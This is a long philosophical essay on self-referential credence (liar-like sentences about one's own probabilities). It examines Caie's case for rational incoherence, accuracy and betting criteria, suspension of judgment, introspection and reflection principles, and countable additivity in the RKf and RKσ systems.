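Michael Caie argues in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that it can be rational to have incoherent credences in sentences like π. One of Caie's arguments relies on introspection much weaker than exact self-knowledge. It assumes only that an agent whose credence in π is at least 1/2 has credence above 1/2 that this is so, and similarly if its credence in π is below 1/2.

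The sentence π is "my credence in π is below 1/2". Suppose that an agent with good access to its own beliefs has credence below 1/2 in π. It then has credence above 1/2 that this is so, which means its credence in π is above 1/2, a contradiction. Its credence in π must therefore be at least 1/2. It then has credence above 1/2 that this is so, so its credence in "not π" is also above 1/2. Its credences in π and "not π" add up to more than 1, so they are incoherent. Caie finds it implausible that rationality could require an agent to have poor access to its own beliefs, and so gives up coherence.

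This argument doesn't work for L. An agent with credence 0.9 in L also has credence 0.9 in "my credence in L is below 1", which is true. Its credences are coherent, and it knows itself well enough to satisfy Caie's assumption.

Caie's other argument is about accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. To calculate it, we square the difference between the agent's credence in each sentence and that sentence's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), then add up the results. Philosophers normally use such measures to defend coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes the original argument, which James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce proved that, for any measure meeting certain conditions, every incoherent credence function has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the world is like.

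For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in an ordinary sentence x and credence 1 in "not x". Its error is 1.25 if x is true and 0.25 if x is false. If it moves to credences of 0.25 and 0.75, its error falls in both cases, to 1.125 and 0.125 respectively.

Caie objects that this reasoning compares the two pairs of credences in the same circumstances, even though, with π, moving from one pair to the other can change them. Caie therefore counts only the error the agent would have if it adopted the credences in question.

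| Credence in π | Credence in "not π" | Error if π is true | Error if π is false | Error the agent would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

According to Joyce's argument, the agent should move from the first row to the second. But this move lowers its credence in π below 1/2, which makes π true and raises the error from 0.25 to 1.125.

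No coherent pair has an error as low as the first row's. A coherent agent has credence x in π and 1 − x in its negation. If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the error is 2x², which is at least 0.5. If x is below 1/2, π is true and the error is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. The incoherent pair in the first row has the lowest error of any pair, because the credence in π alone always contributes at least 0.25.

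### The same calculation for L

If a coherent agent's credence x in L is below 1, L is true and the agent's error is 2(1 − x)². If x is 1, L is false.

| Credence in L | Credence in "not L" | Is L true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.000002 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 2 |

Aiming for accuracy leads the agent towards certainty, but the agent scores badly once it is certain. Every reasoner that satisfies outer reflection has an error of 2, the largest possible for two credences between 0 and 1.

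Allowing incoherent credences does not give the agent a best pair of credences in L and "not L". If its credence in L is below 1, its error is above 0, and some coherent pair closer to 1 and 0 has a smaller error. If its credence in L is 1, its error is at least 1, whatever its credence in "not L", and a coherent pair close enough to 1 and 0 again has a smaller error.

So Caie's criterion counts against coherence for π, but for L it counts only against certainty.

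### What else the criterion would require

In a 2015 reply to Caie, Campbell-Moore argues that Caie's accuracy criterion, not coherence, makes introspection fail, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Campbell-Moore's thesis develops this point with a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at most 1/2. If we assess the agent on this sentence alone, the best credence is exactly 1/2, which makes the sentence true and gives an error of 0.25. But the agent then has a credence of only 1/2 in "my credence in this sentence is at most 1/2", which is too low even for the weak kind of introspection in Caie's first argument.

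Other examples are stranger:

- If we assess the agent on π and "π and π", which are logically equivalent, it does best with credence 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.
- Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its credence is above −1/4 and below 1/2. If we allow negative credences, the best one is −1/4, which makes the sentence false with an error of 0.0625. The best credence between 0 and 1 has an error of 0.25.

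If we simply ruled out negative credences and required equal credences in equivalent sentences, Campbell-Moore argues, accuracy would no longer justify these requirements. In a language that can describe enough sets of credences, the accuracy criterion can require almost anything. For any pair of credences close enough to complete accuracy, some sentence makes that pair the best one.

The criterion also depends on how we measure error. Suppose a sentence is true if its credence is at most 0.5, or if its credence is at most 0.6 and its negation has credence at least 0.2. Two pairs of credences compete, and both make the sentence true:

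| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

Squared error favours the second pair, while absolute error, which adds up the differences without squaring them, favours the first. This matters because absolute error corresponds to losses from betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, at a price equal to its credence, a ticket worth £1 if a sentence is true. If its credence in π is at least 1/2, it pays at least 50p for a worthless ticket on π. If its credence is lower, it sells the ticket for less than 50p and pays out £1. A bookmaker can therefore always take at least 50p from it. With L, the bookmaker can take only 1p from an agent whose credence is 0.99, but £1 from one that is certain.

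Campbell-Moore shows that an agent that minimises its average guaranteed loss on such bets is minimising absolute error. An agent therefore can't always satisfy both Caie's criterion with squared error and the corresponding rule about bets. Campbell-Moore rejects both and thinks the agent shouldn't bet at its credences in these cases. For example, an agent that knows its credence in π is 0.3 can work out that π is true, so it should pay anything up to £1 for the ticket.

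None of this makes Caie's criterion inconsistent, and someone who already accepts incoherence might accept the other oddities too. Losing introspection is harder to accept, because Caie gave up coherence partly to keep it.

### Making a belief true and having evidence for it

A more basic objection is that Caie's criterion assesses the wrong thing. In another of Greaves's cases, which Bowen recounts, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

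If Emily believes that there is a child in front of her, x is 1 and each of the ten has a chance of 0.5 of coming out. Her best credence about each is 0.5, so her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten are sure to come out. She can then be certain that they will, and her total squared error is 1, all of it from her false belief about that child. Denying what she sees makes her more accurate overall, but few people would call it rational.

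The philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein respond by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. We can judge the act by its effects, but we should judge the state by how well it fits the world. By these standards, adopting her denial is effective for Emily, but the denial is a bad state to be in. Campbell-Moore agrees that credences should fit the world rather than change it to match them.

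Caie's recommended credences in π have the same fault as Emily's. The agent is certain of "not π" but keeps its credence in π at 0.5, because lowering it would make π true. This keeps "not π" true, but it is a poor response to the evidence that π is false.

It is less clear what the agent should believe instead. Campbell-Moore compares three ways to choose new credences, starting from 1/3 in π and 2/3 in "not π". The last column applies them to L, starting from 0.9 and 0.1.

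| What the agent minimises | New credences in π and "not π" | New credences in L and "not L" |
|---|---|---|
| The error it would have after the change | 0.5 and 1 | Ever closer to 1 and 0, with no best pair |
| The error it expects, according to its present credences | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| The error given the truth value that its present credences produce | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The first row is Caie's criterion. Under the second, a coherent agent should always keep its current credences, because squared error is a "strictly proper" measure, meaning that every coherent agent expects its own credences to have a lower error than any others. This makes the second row too lenient. Campbell-Moore gives the example of Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads. Her credences can be coherent, so they look best to her, although she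 is completely wrong about her own mind. Similarly, a reasoner that is certain of L expects an error of 0, but its actual error is 2.

Campbell-Moore prefers the third row for an agent that knows its own credences. Such an agent can work out whether π is true and should want its credence in π to match its truth value. But once it moves to credence 1 in π, π becomes false, and it should want to move to 0, which makes π true again. The same happens with L, so the agent's credences never settle, much as in a revision theory.

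The distinction between acts and states therefore removes Caie's reason for incoherence without giving the agent a credence it can keep. In the case of L, the distinction also removes the reason to stop just short of certainty. An agent with credence 0.999 can see that L is true, and if it responds only to that evidence, it will move to 1.

### Suspending judgment

Bowen thinks a rational agent should have a stable attitude to a sentence like π, since it knows in advance how the sentence works. An ordinary person might reasonably keep changing their mind as the truth value changes, but an ideal agent could foresee these changes. Bowen proposes that the agent suspend judgment.

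Being neutral about a sentence is different from having a credence of 0.5 in it. We can be neutral about whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads, but a credence of 0.5 is also right for a coin we know is fair. If we suspend judgment about three independent sentences, it seems natural to suspend judgment about whether all three are true. But if we have a credence of 0.5 in each, our credence that all three are true is 0.125, which is far from neutral.

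Bowen instead represents suspension of judgment by a set of coherent credence functions whose values for the sentence range from below 0.5 to above it, for example from 0.2 to 0.8. A range of 0.8 to 0.9 would count as confidence. The full range from 0 to 1 is allowed, but an agent that updates each function by ordinary Bayesian learning can never narrow it, because the functions that start at 0 and 1 stay there.

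Caie's arguments assume that the agent has a single credence in π, so they don't apply to an agent that suspends judgment. Each function in the set is coherent, which preserves much of the original requirement. Bowen suggests that π is then neither true nor false, so the agent has no reason to move to 0 or 1.

In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, Del Rio doubts that suspending belief corresponds to any arrangement of credences. If Del Rio is right, Bowen's sets don't represent suspension, but an agent could still use them to avoid holding a single credence in π.

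A more serious problem is that we can write a new sentence about the whole set: "Every function in my set gives this sentence a credence below 0.5." If the functions give it credences ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, the sentence is false, and an agent that knows its own set can work this out. It then has no reason to stay neutral. Bowen replies that it should be indeterminate which set represents the agent's attitude to the new sentence, and that further sentences about indeterminacy require further levels of indeterminacy. Bowen also points out that most solutions to the ordinary liar paradox face a similar problem. But on this reply, the agent no longer has the clear view of its own attitudes that Caie wanted to protect.

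Suspending judgment is a worse response to L. When the agent has a set of credence functions, the natural version of L is "Every function in my set gives this sentence a credence below 1." If the functions give it credences from 0.2 to 0.8, the sentence is true, and the agent can again work this out. Its evidence isn't balanced, so neutrality is hard to justify. If any function gives it credence 1, the sentence is false, and the agent has just as good a reason to reject it.

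### What would decide between them

If Emily should take the bribe, we have no reason to object when Caie's agent keeps a credence where it is to be more accurate elsewhere. If she shouldn't, we need to know whether a rational agent must always have some stable attitude available. Under Campbell-Moore's preferred criterion, an agent with a single credence in π has no stable attitude available. Bowen's proposal provides one but requires giving up single credences.

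We also need a way to compare the accuracy of sets of credences with that of single credences. Campbell-Moore reports that no strictly proper measure can score a set with a single number, and suggests giving it a set of scores, one for each credence function in the set. After the thesis, Campbell-Moore held a research fellowship on "Undermining Beliefs and Imprecise Probabilities" from 2019 to 2022, according to the University of Bristol.

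If a set of credence functions ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and we read π and L as sentences about every function in the set, then L is true and π is false. For L, the functions' errors range from 0.08 to 1.28. All of them are worse than the error of 0.02 for a single credence of 0.9, so suspension is clearly less accurate. For π, the errors cover the same range, but some are better than the 0.25 of Caie's incoherent pair and some are worse. We therefore can't use accuracy to choose between Caie and Bowen until we have a rule for comparing a range of errors with a single error.

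## What a reasoner can be certain of about its own credences

Caie gave up coherence so that an agent could keep good access to its own beliefs. The 2013 draft showed that a coherent reasoner can have very good access too. Such a reasoner can't have complete access, and people disagree about whether the missing part matters.

### What outer reflection guarantees

Under outer reflection, if a coherent reasoner gives any positive credence to "a ≤ 'P'(x) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(x) ≤ b. A reasoner that is certain that a < 'P'(x) < b is also certain of this weaker statement, so again a ≤ P(x) ≤ b.

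A certainty of this kind can be false only if P(x) is exactly a or exactly b, as happens with L. If the reasoner is certain that its credence is less than 0.001 away from 0.7, then the credence is at most 0.001 away, and so less than 0.0011 away. We can make these margins as small as we like.

Reports that include their endpoints are never wrong, even when a and b are the same number. For example, if the reasoner gives even a tiny positive credence to "my credence in x is exactly 0.7", then its credence in x is exactly 0.7. Mistakes occur only in strict inequalities and in denials such as "my credence in L is not 1".

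These guarantees also cover beliefs about beliefs. Suppose P(x) is 0.7, and let y be the sentence "'P'(x) is between 0.69 and 0.71". The reasoner is certain of y, so by outer reflection it is also certain that 'P'(y) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on. But outer reflection doesn't make it certain that 'P'(y) is exactly 1. A reasoner can thus be certain of something without being certain that it is certain, and this is hard to prevent.

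### Introspection as an axiom

We might try to close it by law. The obvious axiom to add to RKf is "if the reasoner is certain of x, then it is certain that it is certain of x". Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the result is inconsistent:

1. RKf proves "if 'P'(L) = 1, then not L". By necessitation, the reasoner is certain of this conditional.
2. If the reasoner is certain that 'P'(L) = 1, it is therefore certain of "not L".
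3. By the new axiom, if the reasoner is certain of L, it is certain that 'P'(L) = 1, and so certain of "not L". The credence of L would then be both 1 and 0. The system therefore proves that the reasoner is not certain of L.
4. "The reasoner is not certain of L" is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. By necessitation, it also proves that the reasoner is certain of L, which contradicts step 3.

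Step 4 applies necessitation to a sentence that depends on the new axiom, so the contradiction appears only when the principle is a law that the reasoner must be certain of. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, the proof therefore doesn't show that the principle is false of every reasoner. For example, a reasoner with credence 0.9 in L satisfies the principle for L because it isn't certain of L.

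Two principles about lacking certainty also fail. One is that if the reasoner's credence in x is below 1, it is certain that its credence in x is below 1. Applied to L, this means that if the reasoner's credence in L is below 1, then it is 1. The system therefore proves that the credence in L is 1, which is equivalent to "not L". Necessitation then makes the credence in L 0, which is a contradiction.

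The converse is "if the reasoner is certain that its credence in x is below 1, then its credence in x is below 1". Suppose L is false. Then the reasoner is certain of L, and so is certain that 'P'(L) < 1. By the converse principle, 'P'(L) is below 1, which makes L true. This contradicts the supposition, so the system proves L. Necessitation then gives L credence 1, which makes L false.

One principle of this kind, which the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg calls transparency, is that if the reasoner is certain that it is certain of x, then it is certain of x. Cieśliński and colleagues show that transparency is consistent with RKf by giving an interpretation in which every credence is 0, 1/2 or 1. Transparency excludes the strangest case that RKf allows, in which the reasoner rejects L while being certain that it accepts L. A reasoner that is certain that 'P'(L) = 1 is certain of "not L", so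 its credence in L is 0, but transparency requires that credence to be 1.

The table compares these results with what is true of the reasoners in the 2013 draft.

| Principle | Consistent as an axiom of RKf? | True of every reasoner with outer reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| If certain of x, then certain of being certain of x | No | No, it fails for L |
| If not certain of x, then certain of not being certain of x | No | Yes |
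| If certain of not being certain of x, then not certain of x | No | No, it fails for L |
| If certain of being certain of x, then certain of x | Yes | Yes |

The principle in the second row follows from outer reflection with the endpoints −1 and 1. It describes the reasoner from outside, and nothing requires the reasoner to be certain of it, so necessitation cannot be used to derive a contradiction from it.

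### Trusting one's present credence

Trust in one's own future credences is a different sort of self-knowledge. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a reflection principle, which Spohn (2023) describes as making your present conditional probabilities match tomorrow's probabilities. If I suppose that my credence in rain will be 0.8 tomorrow, then my present credence in rain, given that supposition, should also be 0.8.

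The principle has well-known exceptions. In one, due to David Christensen, a drug makes people confident they can fly. If I expect to take it tomorrow, I shouldn't defer to what I will believe then. Spohn notes that the principle is now known to hold only under restrictions.

No drug can intervene between now and now, so the same-time case looks safe:

P(x given 'P'(x) = a) = a, whenever P('P'(x) = a) is above 0.

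Cieśliński and colleagues prove that adding this principle to RKf leads to a contradiction, although van Fraassen called it "uncontroversial". Suppose the reasoner gives positive credence to "'P'(L) = 1". By the principle, its credence in L given "'P'(L) = 1" is 1. But "'P'(L) = 1" is equivalent to "not L", so this conditional credence is 0. The reasoner must therefore give "'P'(L) = 1" credence 0, and so give L credence 1. This proves 'P'(L) = 1 in the system, so by necessitation the reasoner has credence 1 in "'P'(L) = 1", which contradicts its credence of 0.

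Weakening the exact value to an interval doesn't remove the inconsistency. Cieśliński and colleagues cite Campbell-Moore's result that RKf is also inconsistent with the principle that your credence in x, given that your later credence in x will be between a and b inclusive, should be in that same interval.

The same-time result also causes a problem for the original principle about the future. Suppose an agent follows van Fraassen's principle, expects no new evidence overnight, and will have the same credences tomorrow as today. Let F be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in F tomorrow is below 1. If that credence were below 1, the agent would give positive credence to "not F" tomorrow, and therefore also today. But "not F" means "tomorrow I will be certain of F", so the principle would require the agent's credence in F, given "not F", to be 1, which is absurd. The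 agent will therefore be certain of F tomorrow.

The agent can be certain of this conclusion, because RKf with van Fraassen's principle proves it. If the agent were also certain that its credences wouldn't change, it would be certain of "tomorrow I will be certain of F", and the same absurdity would follow. So it can't be certain that its credences will stay the same tomorrow, even when they will. An anonymous referee supplied the proof. The result is awkward for van Fraassen's principle, which was supposed to express self-trust.

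### An even weaker kind of trust

Same-time reflection may be too strong a requirement. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, considers the much weaker principle that the rational credence in "x, and the rational credence in x is 0" is 0. Someone who gave that conjunction any positive credence would be taking seriously the possibility that x is true but deserves no credence. The conjunction resembles Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "it's raining, but I don't believe it".

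Let Z be a sentence that is true exactly when the rational credence in Z is 0. The weak principle gives credence 0 to "Z, and the rational credence in Z is 0". The second half is equivalent to Z, so the whole conjunction is too. The rational credence in Z is therefore 0, which makes Z true. We have now proved Z, and a sentence we have proved surely shouldn't have credence 0.

Schechter stresses how little logic this uses. Many people blame the ordinary liar paradox on the assumption that every sentence is true or false, or on proof by contradiction, and this argument needs neither. It needs only simple facts about "and", equal treatment of equivalent sentences, and some credence for whatever has been proved. Schechter lists five ways out:

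- reject the weak principle;
- accept that Z both does and doesn't have rational credence 0;
- deny that Z has a rational credence;
- give up one of the assumptions about credence, for example by using a hierarchy of credence symbols;
- deny that "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z.

Schechter thinks each of these has a serious drawback. A related argument starts from the principle that nobody rational is certain of "x, and I am not certain of x". A reasoner with outer reflection violates this principle, because it is certain of that sentence when x is L.

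If we read "rational credence" as the reasoner's own credence, then P(Z) is 0 and Z is true. If P(Z) were positive, outer reflection would make the reasoner certain that it was positive, and so certain that Z was false. The weak principle also holds for this reasoner. If it has any positive credence in "my credence in x is 0", then P(x) is 0, and so is its credence in the combined sentence.

The paradox fails at its last step. We used the weak principle to prove Z, but the reasoner doesn't have to accept that principle just because it is true. If the reasoner is certain that its own credences are coherent, it gives the relevant instance of the principle credence 0. Schechter anticipates the complaint that the principle shouldn't appear in proofs, and replies that a little credence in the relevant instance is enough to restore the paradox. That is correct, so a reasoner that is certain of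 its own coherence has to give that instance no credence at all.

### Outer and inner reflection together

The same thing happens with outer reflection itself. Inner reflection is the corresponding general sentence in the reasoner's own language:

for every sentence x and all rationals a and b, if a < 'P'(x) < b, then 'P'(a < 'P'(x) < b) = 1.

A reasoner would benefit from giving this sentence some credence, however small. It could then update on the sentence in the usual Bayesian way, and perhaps gain more self-knowledge by repeating the process. The later post on the framework, the one that uses the name "outer reflection", grew out of an attempt of this kind. It proves that no coherent reasoner that satisfies outer reflection can give positive credence to the combined claim that 'P' is coherent and inner reflection holds, so the attempt must fail.

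There is a short proof using L. As before, a coherent function here must also be certain of the base theory.

1. Outer reflection makes the reasoner certain of L, and so certain that 'P'(L) < 1.
2. If 'P' is coherent, it gives equal credence to the equivalent sentences L and "'P'(L) < 1". So if 'P'(L) is below 1, then 'P'('P'(L) < 1) is below 1 too.
3. If inner reflection holds and 'P'(L) is below 1, then 'P'(−1 < 'P'(L) < 1) is 1. By coherence, 'P'('P'(L) < 1) is then 1 as well.
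4. Steps 2 and 3 conflict, and the reasoner can follow both of them. It is certain that 'P'(L) < 1, so it is also certain that coherence and inner reflection don't both hold. Their combination has credence 0.

A reasoner can have either kind of reflection without the other. According to the same post, some coherent reasoners are certain of their own coherence and of inner reflection but don't satisfy outer reflection. Such a reasoner can derive L's credence itself, and it becomes certain that 'P'(L) = 1. L is false if its credence is 1, so the reasoner gives L credence 0. Inner reflection is an excellent principle, but accepting it has made the reasoner certain that its credence in L is 1 when it is actually 0.

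The reasoner with outer reflection is in a better position, because it is wrong about its credence in L by less than any positive rational, while the reasoner with inner reflection is wrong by 1. If we have to choose, accurate beliefs about one's credences are better than certainty that those beliefs are accurate.

### Was introspection ever required?

Some philosophers never thought that rational people had to know their own credences, so this won't trouble them. Timothy Williamson argues that we can be in almost any state of mind without being in a position to know that we are. For example, someone who wakes up cold and warms up very slowly can't identify the moment when they stop feeling cold. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their results fit well with Williamson's position, although his reasons have nothing to do with liar sentences.

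*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a coherent agent that lacks introspection in an ordinary setting. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will become certain of heads. If it lands tails, the agent will learn nothing and keep credence 0.5 in each outcome. The agent knows all this about itself.

Suppose the coin lands tails. If the agent were certain that its credence in heads was still 0.5, it could infer that the coin had landed tails. It doesn't make this inference because it has only credence 0.5 that its credence in heads is 0.5, and credence 0.5 that it is certain of heads.

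Same-time reflection fails here too. Conditional on its credence in tails being 0.5, the agent's credence in tails is 1, which seems reasonable because only tails would have left its credence at 0.5. Schechter credits Adam Elga with the point that learning what your credence in a claim was can give you new evidence about that claim. Zollman and Dorst add that same-time reflection for every sentence implies introspection, so anyone who rejects introspection must also reject same-time reflection.

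One test of this agent's rationality is whether a bookmaker with no extra information can exploit it. Today the agent sells the bookmaker a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow the agent must post a price for such tickets. If the price is $1, the bookmaker does nothing. If it is 50 cents, the bookmaker sells the agent two tickets. The agent loses 50 cents either way.

The agent can defend itself by looking at the price it is about to post. If that price is 50 cents, the coin landed tails, and the agent should lower the price to 0. But the agent then knows its own credences, so it lacked introspection only until it had to act on them. Zollman and Dorst report that if the bookmaker instead has to fix all the bets in advance, no set of bets guarantees the agent a loss, even if it never looks at its prices.

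Zollman and Dorst leave open which test is right. They conclude that a failure of introspection can last only if the agent believes the link between its credences and its actions is somewhat unreliable, since otherwise it could infer its credences from its behaviour. They also warn against pursuing self-knowledge regardless of its effect on decisions. The agent could satisfy introspection by ignoring the coin and staying at 0.5 whatever happens, but it would expect its decisions to be no better, and sometimes worse.

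In an ordinary case of this kind, such as the coin, the agent can look at its price, learn the result and settle on a credence. With L, an agent that reads its credence off its price gets accurate information each time but never reaches a credence it can keep.

Rejecting introspection doesn't avoid Schechter's paradox either. Elga and Dorst each proposed a weaker principle about deferring to rational credences, for agents that may not know what those credences are. Schechter shows that Dorst's principle implies the weak principle about credence 0, and that Elga's does too, at least if there are only countably many candidates for the rational credences. I think Williamson and the others are right that a rational agent can be ignorant of its own credences, but this explains only why we can do without the stronger principles. Z is still a problem for anyone who wants a law of self-trust that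 rational agents can use in their own reasoning.

### How far approximate self-knowledge goes

The other way to play down the limits is to argue that nobody needs exact self-knowledge. This view has considerable merit. Outer reflection gives answers that are accurate to any number of decimal places, and the self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that a logical inductor can largely trust its later credences if we replace sharp cutoffs with gradual ones. Campbell-Moore instead keeps introspection exact by stating it with a truth predicate, but that version requires nothing about L.

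Sometimes, though, a tiny error has large effects. A commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent that must choose between two actions, A and B. Action A yields 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B yields 5. G is a liar sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in G is below 0.1. The agent's credence in G is therefore exactly 0.1, so G is false and action A would yield 10.

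But suppose the agent's credence that it will choose A is 0. Outer reflection makes it certain that this credence and its credence in "G is true and I choose A" are both below every positive rational. To work out what A would pay, the agent divides the second credence by the first. Both are practically 0, so knowing each to any number of decimal places doesn't determine their ratio.

The agent can be certain that the ratio is above 0.5. It then calculates that A is worth less than 5, so it chooses B, which fits its credence of 0 that it would choose A. The commenter wasn't certain that the example was coherent, but a reply reported similar trouble in applying the framework to decisions. Accuracy within any margin is therefore enough for determining a credence, but not for every calculation that uses one.

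We can also ask whether the reasoner could at least believe an approximate version of inner reflection. Choose a small positive rational margin ε, and consider:

if a < 'P'(x) < b, then 'P'(a − ε < 'P'(x) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

A reasoner with outer reflection is certain of this for any particular x, a and b. Suppose instead that it gave positive credence to the first half holding and the second half failing. Positive credence in a < 'P'(x) < b means that P(x) really is between a and b inclusive, and so strictly between a − ε and b + ε. The reasoner is then certain, by outer reflection, that 'P'(x) is in this wider interval. It is also certain, by outer reflection again, that its credence in that statement is above 1 − ε. So it gives credence 0 to the second half failing, which contradicts the supposition.

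The reasoner can be certain of every single case of the approximate principle, which is an improvement because exact inner reflection already fails for the single sentence L. But we would like the reasoner to believe the general statement, which covers every x, a and b at once. In the discussion of the impossibility result, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that this too is impossible if the margin ε is small enough, but couldn't remember the details. Someone replied with a sketch of how one might build a suitable liar sentence and asked for it to be checked. Another participant wondered whether the margin could vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody found a good rule for choosing it. The reasoner's credence in the general statement therefore remains unsettled.

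## Certainty about infinitely many cases

L also gives rise to a general statement, and this time we can work out the reasoner's credence in it. A reasoner with outer reflection is certain of every case but gives the general statement credence 0.

### Every case but not all of them

P(L) is 1, so it lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 2 for every positive whole number n. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that 'P'(L) > 1 − 1/n, whichever n we choose. Now consider the general statement:

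for every positive whole number n, 'P'(L) > 1 − 1/n.

The base theory proves that any number below 1 falls short of it by at least 1/n for some n, so the general statement implies that 'P'(L) is not below 1. But the reasoner is certain of L, which is equivalent to 'P'(L) < 1, so it gives the general statement credence 0. The general statement is nevertheless true, because P(L) is 1.

Every finite batch of cases has credence 1, so the Gaifman condition requires the general statement to have credence 1 too. A coherent reasoner with outer reflection gives it credence 0 instead, so no such reasoner can satisfy the condition. A logical inductor violates the condition more mildly, because it stays unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

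The reasoner's beliefs about 'P'(L) don't contradict one another. If 'P'(L) were 0.9999, then L and the first thousand cases would all be true, and for any longer finite list, a value closer to 1 would work. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does, so all these beliefs can be true together in some model.

But that model can't contain only ordinary numbers. In it, 'P'(L) is below 1, so it is at most 1 − 1/N for some N that is a whole number in the model. N must be a nonstandard number, because 'P'(L) is above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

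### No weight on ordinary numbers

The reasoner gives all of its weight to strange models and none to the ordinary numbers.

To state this exactly, we can treat P as a weighting of complete theories, where P(x) is the total weight of the theories that contain x. Call a complete theory standard if it contains every truth about the ordinary numbers and its statements about 'P' correctly describe some function f, which gives each sentence a real number from 0 to 1. The function f need not be P, so a standard theory can be badly wrong about the reasoner. The theorem is that if P is coherent and satisfies outer reflection, every set of standard theories has weight 0:

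1. L has credence 1, so the theories that don't contain L have total weight 0.
2. For each n, "'P'(L) > 1 − 1/n" has credence 1, so the theories that don't contain it also have total weight 0.
3. A list of sets that each have weight 0 has total weight 0, even if the list is infinite. So the theories that contain L and every one of these inequalities have total weight 1.
4. No standard theory contains them all. If one did, f(L) would be above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n, so f(L) would be 1. But the theory also contains L, which requires f(L) to be below 1.

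The third step uses countable additivity, the rule that weights add up correctly over an infinite list of non-overlapping sets. The laws of probability for sentences cover only finite sums, but a comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains why coherent credences still extend to a countably additive weighting. The extension would fail if the weights of a shrinking sequence of sets did not approach zero even though nothing belonged to all of the sets. Compactness prevents this for sets of complete theories picked out by single sentences, because if no theory belongs to every set in the sequence, one of the sets is empty.

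The intended interpretation of the reasoner's language, with ordinary numbers and 'P' standing for P, corresponds to a standard theory, so it has weight 0. This is worse than the case of the infinitely thin dart. The point that the dart hits also has probability 0, but a reasoner watching the dart is certain that it will hit somewhere on the board, whereas a reasoner with outer reflection gives weight 0 to all the ordinary possibilities together.

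The errors can be confined to sentences that contain 'P'. The existence proof works for any consistent base theory without axioms about 'P', so we can choose the set of all arithmetical truths. The reasoner is then certain of all of them, and it puts its weight on nonstandard models that satisfy the same sentences of arithmetic as the ordinary numbers.

Another response is to give up countable additivity. We can then construct a weighting that puts all its weight on standard theories and still gives every sentence the credence that outer reflection requires. The weighting is like a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 although some number must win. For each n, the standard theories in which f(L) is greater than 1 − 1/n but less than 1 have total weight 1, but no theory meets this condition for every n.

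Countable additivity forbids a lottery of this kind, which some people see as an objection to it. *Beyond Finite Additivity* reports that Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal credences, thought finite additivity was enough even for the theorems about long runs of independent trials. For L, the choice between finite and countable additivity changes only how we describe the reasoner. Its credences are the same under both weightings, so it is still certain of each case and certain that the general statement is false.

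### Making generalisation a law

If the reasoner fails to generalise, we could try requiring it to. Cieśliński and colleagues' second system, RKσ, does this by adding countable additivity to laws much like those of RKf. The new law sets the credence in "some number has property A" to the limit of the credences that 0 has A, that 0 or 1 has A, and so on. This is the Gaifman condition, stated for "some" instead of "every". Because the law involves limits, credences in RKσ are real numbers.

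RKσ is consistent, but it is omega-inconsistent. The proof adapts an argument about truth that the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1985. To state it for credence, say that a sentence is certain to depth 1 if the reasoner is certain of it, certain to depth 2 if the reasoner is certain that it is certain to depth 1, and so on. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that is true exactly when S is not certain to every depth. The argument then runs as follows:

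1. Suppose S is certain to every depth. Then the reasoner is certain of S, and so is certain that S is not certain to every depth.
2. The reasoner is also certain that S is certain to depth 1, that it is certain to depth 2, and so on. By countable additivity, it is certain that S is certain to every depth.
3. A coherent reasoner can't be certain of both a statement and its negation. RKσ therefore proves that S is not certain to every depth. That is equivalent to S, so RKσ proves S as well.
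4. By necessitation, RKσ proves that S is certain to depth 1. Applying necessitation again gives a proof for depth 2, then depth 3, and so on.

RKσ thus proves that S is certain to depth 1, to depth 2, and so on for each particular depth, but it also proves that there is some depth to which S is not certain. *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) uses the original version of S, which is about truth. This version holds exactly when putting "it is true that" in front of it some number of times produces a falsehood.

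Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, lists what the argument needs. Besides necessitation, there are three principles about truth, which here become principles about certainty:

- the reasoner is never certain of both a statement and its negation;
- if it is certain of "if x then y" and of x, it is certain of y;
- if it is certain of every case of a generalisation, it is certain of the generalisation.

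RKf satisfies all of these principles except the last, so the argument fails at its second step. In RKσ, the last principle follows from countable additivity.

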